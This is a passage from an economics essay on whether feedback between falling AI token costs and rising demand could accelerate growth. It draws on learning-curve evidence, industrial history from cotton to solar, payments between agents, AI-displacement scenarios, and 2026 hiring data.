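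To get around this, Lafond and colleagues studied American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, largely regardless of price, and output rose and fell sharply instead of growing steadily. Ford's M-20 armored car shows why these swings help. Monthly production peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the next spring, but the labor hours per car kept falling, roughly in line with the total built. Across three datasets, including one covering 523 products, experience and time each accounted for about half of the fall in cost. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reaches the same conclusion.

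This is the best evidence that demand itself can lower costs, though the effect varied widely between products. Lafond and colleagues can't tell how much of the savings came from practice and how much from research that grew along with production. The distinction hardly matters for the loop, because more orders led to lower costs either way. A bigger problem is that AI costs may not respond to demand as truck and aircraft costs did, especially if most of the savings in AI come from new algorithms.

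The question is still open for other technologies. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) write in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that nobody yet knows whether time or total deployment predicts costs better, and that the two forecasts will diverge once growth in solar and wind power slows. They expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if its cost keeps falling with time, and $12 to $15 if it falls with total deployment.

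### Combining the learning curve with demand

A simple illustration shows how strong the loop from price to demand and back to price might be. Assume that AI follows a learning curve, that sellers charge what a token costs them, and that sales respond only to price. Cost then falls as Q^(−b), sales per period rise as price^(−ε), and total output grows at the speed

dQ/dt = Q^(bε)

This is the earlier equation for a quantity that feeds on itself, with a loop strength of b × ε. The full elasticity counts here because the loop runs through the number of tokens sold, whereas only the part above one counted in the link from price to revenue.

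With a learning rate of 20 percent, self-sustaining acceleration requires an elasticity above 1 ÷ 0.32, or about 3.1. The next table shows other cases. An elasticity of 1.1 is close to Demirer and colleagues' estimate for a single seller, and 2.5 is the generous reading of Bain's figures for 2025.

| Learning rate | b | Loop strength if elasticity is 1.1 | Loop strength if elasticity is 2.5 | Elasticity needed for acceleration |
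|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 6.6 |
| 20 percent | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 3.1 |
| 30 percent | 0.51 | 0.57 | 1.29 | 1.9 |
| 40 percent | 0.74 | 0.81 | 1.84 | 1.4 |

At a loop strength of 0.35, growth fades quickly. If total output starts growing at 100 percent a year, after ten years it is growing at only 13 percent a year and the price is 37 percent of its starting level. If experience causes only half of the measured fall in cost, as in the wartime data, a measured learning rate of 20 percent corresponds to a true b of 0.16, and the loop strength drops to about 0.18.

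AI prices have fallen much faster than this. With a 20 percent learning rate, cumulative output would have to rise almost 150-fold in a year to produce even a fivefold fall in price. Either AI has a much higher learning rate, or most of the fall came from something other than cumulative output. The evidence on algorithms favors the second explanation.

The illustration leaves out technical progress from outside the loop, and it also leaves out better models and new customers, which raise demand at any given price. Nordhaus's model includes both. In it, output grows at the rate

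(aε + d) / (1 − bε)

so the loop multiplies growth from outside causes by 1 ÷ (1 − bε). At a loop strength of 0.35 the multiplier is about 1.5. If outside causes alone would make use grow by 20 percent a year, the loop raises that to a little over 30 percent. A loop too weak to sustain itself can therefore still make a boom considerably larger, but when the outside causes stop, growth fades.

Demand may also respond more to price over several years, as firms redesign their software around cheap tokens. With an elasticity of 2.5, a 20 percent learning rate gives a loop strength of 0.80 and a multiplier of about five. A small error in the elasticity or the learning rate would then change the multiplier a lot, because the multiplier grows without limit as the loop strength approaches one.

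Estimating both the elasticity and b from the same price and sales data would give a meaningless result. Bain's figures give an elasticity of 2.5 if treated as a response to price. If they are treated as a learning curve, and total output is assumed to have grown in step with use, they give a b of 0.41. Apart from rounding, the two multiply to one, as they would for any price and sales figures, because each is the reciprocal of the other. Measuring the loop would require a change in demand unrelated to price, like the wartime orders, and a change in price unrelated to demand.

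## Which industries grew this way before, and what slowed them?

Lower prices and growing markets have fed each other before, and the Ford Model T is one of the clearest examples. The car cost about $950 in 1908, when Ford made 10,000 of them. By 1924 Ford was making 2 million a year at $300 each, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Cost and Production of Ford Vehicles, 1908-1924*. Consumer prices nearly doubled over those years, so the car's real price fell about sixfold while output rose 200-fold.

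If price explained all of that growth, the elasticity of demand was about 3. The true figure was probably lower, because incomes also rose and governments built roads. But demand clearly did lower costs, because an assembly line is worth building only for a company that can sell many cars. *Ford's Model T*, a history of the car by The Henry Ford museum, reports that dealers had 15,000 orders before the factory had finished a single car, nearly twice the previous year's total sales. Ford outgrew its Detroit plant, moved to a much larger one at Highland Park in 1910, and had a moving assembly line there by the end of 1913.

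Other carmakers' prices fell too. Raff and Trajtenberg (1997), in *Quality-Adjusted Prices for the American Automobile Industry*, found that the price of a car of the same quality fell by 5 percent a year between 1906 and 1940, and faster in the first decade or so. They attribute 60 percent of the fall to better production methods and the rest to better cars.

Eventually, most families who wanted a car and could afford one had bought one. Cars last for years, so many new sales only replaced old cars. Ford had changed the Model T very little while rivals offered newer designs, and its low price no longer made up for the difference. Ford stopped making the Model T in May 1927, after building more than 15 million.

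All this added little to American growth. Two million cars at $300 come to $600 million, about 0.7 percent of the country's output in 1924. At the 1908 price, adjusted for inflation, they would have been worth about 4 percent of output, or a quarter of a percentage point of growth a year over 16 years. That estimate is too high because most buyers would not have paid the 1908 price, but it also leaves out the roads, filling stations and suburbs that followed.

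### Cotton, coal and steam

The British cotton industry expanded in a similar way more than a century earlier. The price of fine cotton yarn fell from 38 shillings a pound in 1786 to under 7 in 1807. British mills used less than 10 million pounds of raw cotton a year around 1780 and more than 1,000 million in 1860. The growing market supported larger mills and specialist machine makers, whose improvements spread from mill to mill. Much of the cloth went abroad, where it replaced handmade cloth, so some of the growth came from taking sales from other producers. Foreign mills later bought the same kinds of machines, and British output peaked in 1913.

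In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) estimates that the British economy grew by 0.6 percent a year in 1760–80 and 1.7 percent a year in 1780–1831. More workers and more capital account for most of the increase. If cotton made up 5 percent of the economy and grew by 7 percent a year, both plausible round numbers for the period, it added about a third of a percentage point to annual growth.

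Steam took much longer to matter. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Britain got as much power from water as from steam until 1830. The country's installed steam power rose from 35,000 horsepower in 1800 to 160,000 in 1830, but this growth did not bring the cost down. One horsepower of steam cost a typical Lancashire textile mill £20.40 a year in both years.

The cost fell once engineers could build reliable high-pressure boilers, in the 1840s, and understood the theory of heat. It was £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910, and by 1907 Britain had 9.7 million horsepower. Demand played some part. Engineers first used high pressure in the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was so expensive that saving it paid well. Steam engines also pumped water out of coal mines, which helped fuel more engines. But the timing suggests that steam was held back for decades by a lack of knowledge, which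 more customers could not quickly supply.

Crafts' figures also allow a rough check on the Jevons paradox. For the same work, engines burned about 5 pounds of coal in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds in the early twentieth. If 5 pounds was still typical in 1870, engines' total coal use nearly doubled by 1907, because horsepower rose 4.7-fold. Coal use did rise, as Jevons predicted, but the British economy also doubled in size over those years, which could account for the whole increase.

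### Chips and solar panels

The semiconductor industry has grown this way for longer than the car industry did. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell processors of 2024 have 208 billion. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, estimates that the price of a given amount of computer performance fell about 20 percent a year in the late twentieth century, which comes to almost 99 percent over 20 years. Sales of each generation of chips paid for the factories and research behind the next. Software companies expected faster chips and wrote more demanding programs, which gave customers a reason to buy the new chips.

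The cost of computing fell less than the price of chips. David notes that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, including training, maintenance and support. Chipmakers also faced limits. Around 2005, heat stopped them from raising processor speeds as they had before, and the most advanced factories now cost tens of billions of dollars. Demand has held up better than supply because new uses kept appearing, from calculators and personal computers to phones and AI.

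Governments supplied much of the early demand for solar panels. Adjusted for inflation, the price of panels has fallen from about $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s to well under 50 cents now, while world capacity has grown from a few megawatts to about 2 million megawatts. From 2000, Germany guaranteed a high price for solar electricity, which made panels worth buying long before they could compete with coal. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, built larger factories to meet the orders and cut costs as they did so. Like the American military's wartime orders, these subsidies raised demand independently of any fall in price. But research and cheaper silicon also lowered costs in those years, so it is hard to tell how much the extra orders contributed.

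Solar panels are now so cheap that other factors limit their spread. Land, installation and a grid connection make up most of the cost of a new solar farm in many countries. Solar farms in the same region also produce most of their electricity at the same hours, so each new one lowers the midday price they all receive.

Solar power's effect on growth is limited because it mostly replaces electricity that people already had. The world spends roughly 3 percent of its output on electricity. If solar power halved that bill over ten years, it would add about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth. The total may be higher, because cheap electricity could also make new industries possible and China gains from exporting panels.

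### Why demand stops responding

The economist James Bessen has a simple explanation for why such booms end. Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, starts from the fact that people value different uses of a product differently. Someone might pay a great deal for a first set of clothes but buy cloth for curtains only if it is cheap. People buy for every use that is worth more to them than the price, so demand at price p is the number of uses worth more than p. The elasticity of demand is then

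ε = p × f(p) / [1 − F(p)]

where f(p) is the density of uses worth exactly p and 1 − F(p) is the share worth more than p. When the price is high, few people can afford the product, and a small cut brings in many new uses relative to the old ones. When the price is low, people already buy for almost every use they have.

If the values follow an exponential distribution, one of the cases Bessen works through, the elasticity is proportional to the price. A product with an elasticity of 3 today will have an elasticity of 1 after its price falls by two thirds, and 0.3 after its price falls by 90 percent. As the price falls, total spending rises until the elasticity reaches 1, then shrinks.

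Bessen fitted a model of this kind to long American records for three industries. The next table gives his elasticities at the start and end of each record. The loop strengths come from applying the previous section's formula to these elasticities, assuming a learning rate of 20 percent throughout.

| Product | Early elasticity | Early loop strength | Late elasticity | Late loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
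| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.69 | 0.02 (1995) | 0.01 |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 1.12 | 0.16 (1982) | 0.05 |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 2.18 | 0.15 (2007) | 0.05 |

On these assumptions, steel and cars both began with a loop strength above one, which is enough for growth to speed up by itself. So self-sustaining acceleration may well have happened before, in single industries and for a limited time. It ended because buyers got most of what they wanted, even though costs kept falling.

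The same change explains what happened to jobs. If a worker can make twice as much cloth, a mill needs half as many workers for the same output, so employment grows only if sales more than double. American consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold in the nineteenth century while output per worker rose nearly 30-fold, and the industry hired more people. After demand became inelastic, further gains in output per worker cut jobs. The number of US production workers making cotton and synthetic cloth fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, although imports caused some of the later losses.

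Bessen's model fits the historical data closely, but the falling elasticity comes partly from the model's assumptions. He proves that the elasticity must fall along with the price for several common distributions, including the lognormal one he used. The model also assumes a fixed set of uses, so it can't account for inventions that create new ones.

The history of lighting shows how much new uses can matter. In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) combined three centuries of British fuel prices with estimates, many of them from Nordhaus, of how much light each kind of lamp gives. They estimated the elasticity of demand in overlapping 50-year periods. In the table, prices are in pounds of the year 2000, and spending is price times use. A million lumen-hours is roughly the light a 100-watt bulb gives in 100 hours.

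| Year | Price per million lumen-hours | Use per person, lumen-hours | Spending per person | Price elasticity in that decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | £8,000 | 1,100 | £9 | 1.2 |
| 1850 | £2,600 | 13,000 | £34 | 1.5 |
| 1900 | £250 | 255,000 | £64 | 0.9 |
| 1950 | £18 | 3.1 million | £56 | 0.5 |
| 2000 | £2.50 | 13 million | £33 | 0.6 |

The elasticity stayed near 1.2 until the 1840s, rose to a peak of 1.7 in the 1860s, and then fell, as Bessen's model would predict. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that gas and kerosene lamps made it practical to work, study and meet people after dark, so households found more uses for light as it got cheaper. A forecast in 1830 that demand would soon fade would have been 70 years too early.

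In the twentieth century, light use per person rose another 50-fold, but spending per person halved. A lighting industry that paid for its research out of sales would have had less money to spend in 2000 than in 1900. AI companies face the same danger if token use rises sharply after the elasticity has fallen below one.

These estimates are uncertain, particularly for the early years. Fouquet and Pearson discarded implausible results for income between about 1850 and 1870, and warn that the elasticities may be artifacts of the method. The spending figures, which don't depend on the method, show the same rise and fall, though higher incomes also contributed to the rise.

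### Factories that had to be rebuilt

Demand can also be slow to appear, even for a technology with obvious advantages. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but David (1990) found that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about two more decades to reach half.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long steel shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to each machine. Owners who electrified often kept this arrangement and used a motor to turn each section of shaft, a system called group drive. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* explains that they were often disappointed with the savings because they had replaced the engine without changing the rest of the factory.

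The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. Without the overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-story building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. One department could stop for repairs while the others kept running. But all this required a new factory, and few owners wanted to scrap one that still worked.

American companies did rebuild in the 1920s, and manufacturing productivity grew much faster. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) measures this with total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it. In manufacturing, it grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growing by less than 1 percent a year. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

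Electricity was only part of the cause. The end of mass immigration from Europe helped make industrial labor 50 to 70 percent more expensive, relative to other prices, than it had been a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use less labor and train the workers they had. David and Wright think electrification and higher labor costs reinforced each other, and they don't try to separate their effects.

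The surge was much smaller in the economy as a whole. Total factor productivity in the private economy rose by 22 percent over the decade, or about 2 percent a year, compared with 76 percent in manufacturing and 14 percent in farming. The surge almost disappears over longer periods. David (2000) cites estimates that adjust for the quality of labor and capital, in which productivity grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1890 to 1929 and about as fast from 1929 to 1966.

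A company that gives its staff an AI agent and changes nothing else is in much the same position as a factory owner with group drive. The delay could be much shorter this time, because software is easier to rebuild than a factory and agents can do part of the rebuilding. Delays were already getting shorter. Crafts estimates that steam had its largest effect on productivity about 80 years after Watt's engine, and electricity about 40 years after the first power stations.

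### Why national growth stayed at a few percent

Crafts calculated how much steam power contributed to British productivity growth and compared it with estimates for computers, software and telecommunications equipment in the United States. All the figures are in percentage points of annual growth in output per worker or per hour.

| Technology | Period | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, including railways (Britain) | 1800–30 | 0.02 |
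| | 1850–70 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Computing and telecoms (United States) | 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

At its peak, computing accounted for nearly three quarters of American productivity growth, which was still only 2.4 percent a year.

The contributions are small because a technology adds to national growth roughly in proportion to its share of the economy. In David's example, the computer hardware in use in the United States grew by about 17 percent a year from 1987 to 1993, and software by 15 percent. The earnings on them made up only 0.9 and 0.7 percent of national output, so together they added about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth (0.17 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.7). Stationary steam engines likewise accounted for only about 2 percent of British income, even in the decades before the First World War.

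An industry that makes up 1 percent of the economy and grows by 30 percent a year raises national growth from 2 percent to only about 2.3 percent. If its prices held steady and it kept growing at that pace for 19 years, it would make up half of the economy, and national growth would be 16 percent. None of the industries in this section came close to that. Their prices fell as their output rose, and their customers eventually had as much as they wanted.

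These calculations don't count what other industries gained by reorganizing around steam or computers, and they can't show how fast the economy would have grown if people had invested in something else. Even modest percentages can matter a great deal. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity growth in the Industrial Revolution*, concludes that new technology explains the whole acceleration in British output per worker, which allowed the population to grow rapidly without a fall in living standards.

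### How AI might be different

AI's supporters reasonably argue that it differs from cars and lamps because people can have enough light but are unlikely to run out of uses for work in general. If AI can do many kinds of work, companies can use the same chips for another market when one fills up. Pay for labor also makes up a far larger share of the economy than any machine has. Labor has a weight of 60 percent in Crafts' British growth accounts. If agents could replace workers in every job and that weight stayed the same, an effective workforce that grew by 50 percent a year would add 30 percentage points to annual growth.

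But steam, electricity and computers also had many uses, and people made similar predictions about them. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that computing and telecommunications were among those "perhaps once-in-a-century events" that change the structure of an economy. Annual productivity growth in America then rose by about 0.9 percentage points, but it slowed again in the mid-2000s.

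All of these machines needed people to work with them, which may not be true of AI. Bessen found that of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. In the others, machines took over some tasks and left the rest to people, so the supply of workers still limited how much the economy could produce. In 2018 he expected AI to follow the same pattern for another 10 or 20 years, although he thought it might completely replace many more occupations after that.

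Supporters point to research as the other exception. Cheap cloth did not help anyone invent a better loom, whereas computers do help engineers design better chips. But until recently, people had to think of the experiments and interpret the results. OpenAI's Sol did part of that work too when it ran hundreds of experiments to make its own drafting model faster, though engineers still directed it.

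## Who buys what AI agents produce?

The markets for cars and lamps grew more slowly once people had enough of them. AI agents might seem to escape that limit because they also buy things, including compute, data, software and the services of other agents. *Machine Economy Rising* (2026), a report from the investment data firm PitchBook, describes a market in which agents find services, trade and create value with little or no human involvement. It cites an estimate that "agent GDP" had reached $36 billion a year by July 2026.

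An AI agent buys on behalf of a person or a company, which pays the bill. Economists call this derived demand, meaning demand that depends on demand for something else. A bakery, for example, buys flour only because its customers want bread, and it buys less when they stop coming. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a paper by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on agents as buyers and sellers, points out that a customer shopping for a gas grill wants the grill and gets no enjoyment from watching an agent compile price lists. Everything agents buy while serving customers therefore depends on final demand, which consists of purchases for consumption, investment, government use or export.

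### Payments between agents

Suppose a couple pays an agent $100 to plan a vacation. The planning agent pays a search agent $60 to find flights and hotels, the search agent pays a data service $30 for current prices, and the data service pays $10 for compute. For simplicity, the compute supplier buys nothing.

| Seller | Receives | Pays to the next seller | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | $100 | $60 | $40 |
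| Search agent | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Data service | $30 | $10 | $20 |
| Compute supplier | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Total | $200 | $100 | $100 |

The four sellers take in $200, but GDP rises by only $100. Statisticians count only what the final buyer pays. They get the same total by adding up each seller's value added, which is its receipts minus what it paid other businesses. Adding up all the receipts would count the compute four times, because its $10 is part of every price in the chain. If the work instead passed through ten specialist agents that kept $10 each, payments would total $550 and GDP would still rise by $100.

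Agents add to output when the couple gets more for its money. If a better chain of agents plans the same trip for $50, the couple can spend the other $50 on dinner, and the economy produces a dinner as well as the trip plan.

Some business purchases do count as final. A company that buys a server, or software it will use for years, is investing, and GDP includes investment. The tokens an agent uses up answering a customer's email are an input, like the bakery's flour.

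PitchBook measures the machine economy in three layers: software and labor spending that moves to agents, the infrastructure agents use, and new value from markets where agents trade with one another. But money that moves from a software license to an agent is existing spending, and the price of an agent's work already includes the cost of the infrastructure. Trade among agents adds new value only if someone outside the chain of agents eventually pays for the result. Even if the whole $36 billion were value added, it would be less than 0.04 percent of world output.

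### How much AI use comes from agents

PitchBook also argues that human use can't explain the growth in tokens, and the evidence on this point is much better. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenRouter's records to separate agents from other users. It counts a response as an agent's if the model ended it by calling an outside tool, for example to run code or read a file.

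| Month | Agents' tokens, trillions | Other tokens, trillions | Agents' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| September 2025 | 1.8 | 19.6 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 5.6 | 20.4 | 21.5% |
| April 2026 | 49.2 | 42.0 | 53.9% |
| September 2026 (27 days) | 371.1 | 112.2 | 76.8% |

In the year to September 2026, agents' use grew about 200-fold and all other use less than sixfold.

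Agents' requests are long, so this doesn't mean that agents do three quarters of the work. In a sample from June to October 2026, requests averaged about 48,000 tokens for agent tasks, 61,000 for coding and 9,500 for everything else. Agent tasks and coding accounted for two thirds of the tokens but, by these averages, only about a quarter of the requests.

Token counts also exaggerate the money involved. Mboizi (2026), in *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans*, reports an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that agents use five times as many tokens as people do. About 85 percent of the usage is cached input, which is repeated text that sellers charge less for. OpenAI's Sol costs $4 per million tokens of new input and 40 cents per million tokens of cached input. Input with that mix costs an average of 94 cents per million tokens, so five million tokens of it cost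 about 1.2 times as much as one million tokens of new input.

Actual spending shows a similar gap. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) found in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* that agents' share of the dollars spent on OpenRouter rose more slowly than their share of tokens. They estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's tokens. Many of its users are developers, so agents' share of AI use could be much lower worldwide than on OpenRouter.

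### Trades that were not worth the trouble

Agents could still raise final demand by making it easier to buy things. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the costs of using a market, such as learning prices, negotiating and writing contracts, help determine how people organize an economy. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to do this work very cheaply. People would then try things they now consider too much trouble.

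Suppose fixing a dripping tap is worth $200 to a homeowner, and a plumber would do it for $150. Finding a plumber, comparing quotes and arranging a visit would take her three hours, which she values at $90 in total. That is more than the $50 the two could gain between them, so she leaves the tap unrepaired. If an AI agent makes the arrangements for $5, the repair goes ahead. GDP rises by the price of the repair if the plumber would otherwise have been idle, but if he was already fully booked, her repair takes the place of someone else's.

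Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt AI agents first where they already pay intermediaries, as in real estate and recruitment. Part of the effect is to remove a fee. Home buyers who avoid a $10,000 commission are better off, but GDP doesn't rise unless they spend the money on something else and the economy has the capacity to produce it.

Easier searching can also congest a market. If job applications take almost no effort to send, employers may receive thousands for each vacancy and take longer to find the right person. Shahidi and colleagues don't estimate the size of any of these effects and leave the net benefit to future research. The argument seems sound to me as an account of a one-time gain, but once searching takes almost no effort, agents can't make it much easier.

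### Growth without many consumers

Consumption makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, but an economy can grow with a much smaller share if it uses the rest of its output to build machines. Suppose machines can do all the work, including building more machines. Every $100 of machines produces $50 of output a year, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. If the owners reinvest 30 percent of output, they add $15 of new machines and lose $10 of old ones, so the economy grows by 5 percent a year. If they reinvest 80 percent, it grows by 30 percent a year, which is explosive growth. People in the faster economy consume less than a third as much at first, but more after about six years.

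China is a mild real-world example. It has invested more than 40 percent of its output in most years since the mid-2000s and grew quickly for much of that time, though it built more apartments than people wanted to buy. Investors usually build because they expect someone to want the eventual product, so weak consumption can discourage investment too. The effect is weaker if the owners are willing to wait a long time or care more about accumulating wealth than spending it.

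In *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Scott Alexander imagined an extreme case in which an economic loop forms by accident and involves no people. One company builds mining robots from steel and sells them for money or more steel. Another company buys the robots and uses them to produce steel. National accounts would count the robots as investment because they are durable machines, so GDP could rise for as long as the two companies kept expanding, even if no person ever benefited.

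Consulting by RPM's *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), a reply from an economics blog, objects that Alexander has ignored who owns the iron ore. If people own the mines, the robots can't multiply without the owners' permission. That is true, but the owners might well agree, because companies in a fast-growing loop could outbid other customers for the ore. The owners would then have money to spend, and the loop would be serving people again, although perhaps very few of them. It would serve no people only if the companies owned the ore and no human shareholder could claim the profits.

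### Output that is worth less than it seems

People may also pay for agents' work and not get what they wanted. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of having an agent do a task with the cost of checking the result. More compute lowers the cost of doing the task, but checking takes human time and expertise, so its cost falls much more slowly. A company may therefore profit from using unchecked work, especially if other people bear part of the risk.

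An AI agent's work can meet every measurable target and still fail to do what the buyer needs. For example, a program might pass all its tests but contain a serious security flaw. The national accounts would record an investment when the customer paid for the program, but the damage might come years later. Catalini and colleagues call such output "counterfeit utility" and warn of a "Hollow Economy", in which nominal output is high but its real value to people collapses. Using a second AI to check the first may not help much, because both can miss the same errors. Companies that automate junior jobs also train fewer of the experts who could later check the work.

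This warning comes from a theoretical model, which doesn't measure how much of agents' current output is worthless. Customers usually stop paying for work once they discover it is bad, so the problem should be worst where errors take years to appear or harm someone other than the buyer. GDP can also understate what agents produce. If a 32-cent check by an agent replaces a $500 legal review of the same quality, spending falls even though the client loses nothing. Statisticians try to correct for such changes, but this is hard for services.

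### A loop that runs the other way

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, published by the investment research firm CitriniResearch in February 2026, describes how AI could shrink the demand it depends on. It takes the form of an imaginary memo from June 2028, which the firm presents as a scenario, not a prediction. In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and share prices have fallen 38 percent from their peak.

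When AI gets good enough to replace office staff, companies lay them off. The former employees spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue. To protect their profits, those companies lay off more people and buy more AI. That spending pays for further improvements in AI, which make the next layoffs possible.

In an ordinary recession, falling sales lead companies to invest less, which might slow AI down. CitriniResearch argues that falling sales would not have this effect because AI replaces a larger expense. Its example is a company that spends $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, then shifts to $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. The company's AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall by $15 million.

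High-paid workers matter especially here because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of all consumer spending, according to CitriniResearch. It suggests that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment could reduce discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent. Households would draw on savings at first, so the damage would not show for two or three quarters. Many people who lost office jobs would then take lower-paid work, pushing down wages for that work, and some would struggle to pay mortgages that had looked safe.

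Of the $30 million that the staff lose in this example, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the company keeps the other $15 million. Suppose the staff spent 90 percent of their pay on consumption, and the people who now receive the money spend 40 percent of it that way. Consumption falls by $15 million, from $27 million to $12 million. If someone invests an extra $15 million in data centers, or the government spends it, total demand stays the same. If nobody does, other companies lose sales and the spiral can begin.

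### Would anything stop the spiral?

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days with *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). The reply starts from the fact that GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports, so it can't rise unless at least one of them does. This is a good objection to what CitriniResearch calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. It is a weaker objection to the scenario as a whole, because a shortage of demand can make output fall, and GDP does shrink in CitriniResearch's account of 2027.

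Citadel Securities also argues that cheaper production lowers prices, which lets people buy more with the same income. If wages fall by 10 percent but prices fall by 15 percent, a worker who keeps her job can buy about 6 percent more. Prices may not fall this way without competition, since a company without rivals can keep its savings as profit. Lower prices also don't reduce debts. A mortgage payment that took 30 percent of the worker's old wage takes 33 percent of her new one. A central bank can limit this damage by keeping the general price level from falling. Someone who has lost all their income gains little from lower prices.

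If companies keep the savings, their owners can spend or invest them. Citadel Securities accepts that owners consume a smaller part of an extra dollar than workers do, but says demand collapses only if investment opportunities also run out. The effect on demand depends heavily on who owns the machines. If most households held shares in AI companies, some of the lost wages would come back to them as dividends. If a few people owned nearly everything, demand would depend much more on their willingness to keep investing.

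In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, British output per person rose but wages stagnated. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes this period as the "Engels' pause", which the economist Robert Allen named after Friedrich Engels, who had noticed the pattern. Analysts at the Bank of America Institute saw profits gaining on wages again in February 2026. The British case suggests that weak wages don't necessarily stop growth, although they can make it much less useful to most people.

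Governments could make up for lost demand with transfers to households or with their own purchases. CitriniResearch doubts that lower interest rates would work, because AI rather than expensive credit caused the layoffs. Lower rates might not bring back a product manager's job if an agent could do it for $200 a month, but they could still encourage other spending. Transfers could replace part of the manager's lost income. If agents had increased what the economy could produce, the government could also pay out more before causing inflation.

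The difficulty is mostly political. The US government gets much of its revenue from taxes on wages, so its revenue would fall just as more people needed help. In the scenario, politicians consider a tax on AI compute and a public share of AI profits but can't agree on either. Citadel Securities expects democratic governments to act before things get that bad, which seems likely if displacement takes a decade but less certain if it takes two years.

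Citadel Securities thinks agents would replace office workers slowly. Replacing office work on this scale would take far more compute than companies now use, and the rising price of compute would leave some workers cheaper than agents. It also notes that in 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes expected productivity growth to bring a 15-hour working week, but people mostly chose to consume more instead. But they could do so because they still earned wages, so this history is less reassuring if agents also replace people in new industries.

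### What has happened to jobs

The labor market in 2026 did not match the scenario. Citadel Securities put American unemployment at 4.28 percent in February, and it was still near that level in late 2026. The firm also found that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year. Data center construction had increased hiring in the building trades.

There are signs of an effect on hiring, though. Borri and colleagues examined 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 listed American companies. They measured each company's exposure to agents by how closely its share price followed weekly growth in agents' token use, after adjusting for movements in the overall stock market. A company one standard deviation more exposed, roughly the difference between an average company and one in the top sixth, had 2.1 percent lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months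 and 3.2 percent lower growth over nine.

They then looked at Anthropic's September 2025 release of Claude Code 2.0, which lets agents carry out longer programming tasks. Before the release, more exposed companies had not been advertising jobs differently from less exposed ones. In the six months afterward, growth in job advertisements was 4.7 percent lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure. The reduction was mainly in non-senior jobs, and advertised wages did not decline.

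The comparison with the period before the release makes it more likely that agents caused some of the change. But share prices can follow AI use for many reasons, and one of the largest effects was in health care, which isn't an obvious place for agents to replace staff first. The study also compares companies with one another, so it can't show whether total hiring fell, because people whom one company didn't hire may have found work at another.

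Borri and colleagues cite payroll research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that finds weaker employment growth among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, mostly because companies hired fewer of them. Slower hiring could reduce consumer spending even without mass layoffs, but young workers earn less than the experienced professionals whose lost income drives the spiral CitriniResearch describes.

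## Why might a workforce that can be copied speed up a whole economy?

A company that wants another machine can order one, but a country that wants another million workers must attract them from abroad or wait about 20 years for children to grow up. If AI agents and robots could do everything that workers do, the country could build more of those instead. Many growth models predict explosive growth in that case.

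Economists often describe an economy with the equation

Y = A × K^a × L^(1 − a)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers), L is labor, A now stands for the level of technology, and a measures how strongly output responds to capital. In rich countries a is about one third. If labor and technology stay the same, doubling the capital raises output by only 26 percent. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the example of handing out more and more laptops, which helps until nobody is left to use them.

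In the earlier example of an economy run entirely by machines, owners who reinvested 30 percent of output got growth of 5 percent a year. If the same machines need workers, and labor and technology stay fixed, capital still grows by 5 percent at first. But output grows more slowly than capital, while wear and tear grows as fast as capital. Once capital has risen by 84 percent and output by 22 percent, all the reinvested output goes to replacing what wears out, and growth stops. To keep growing, the economy needs more workers or better technology.

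### When machines can do all the work

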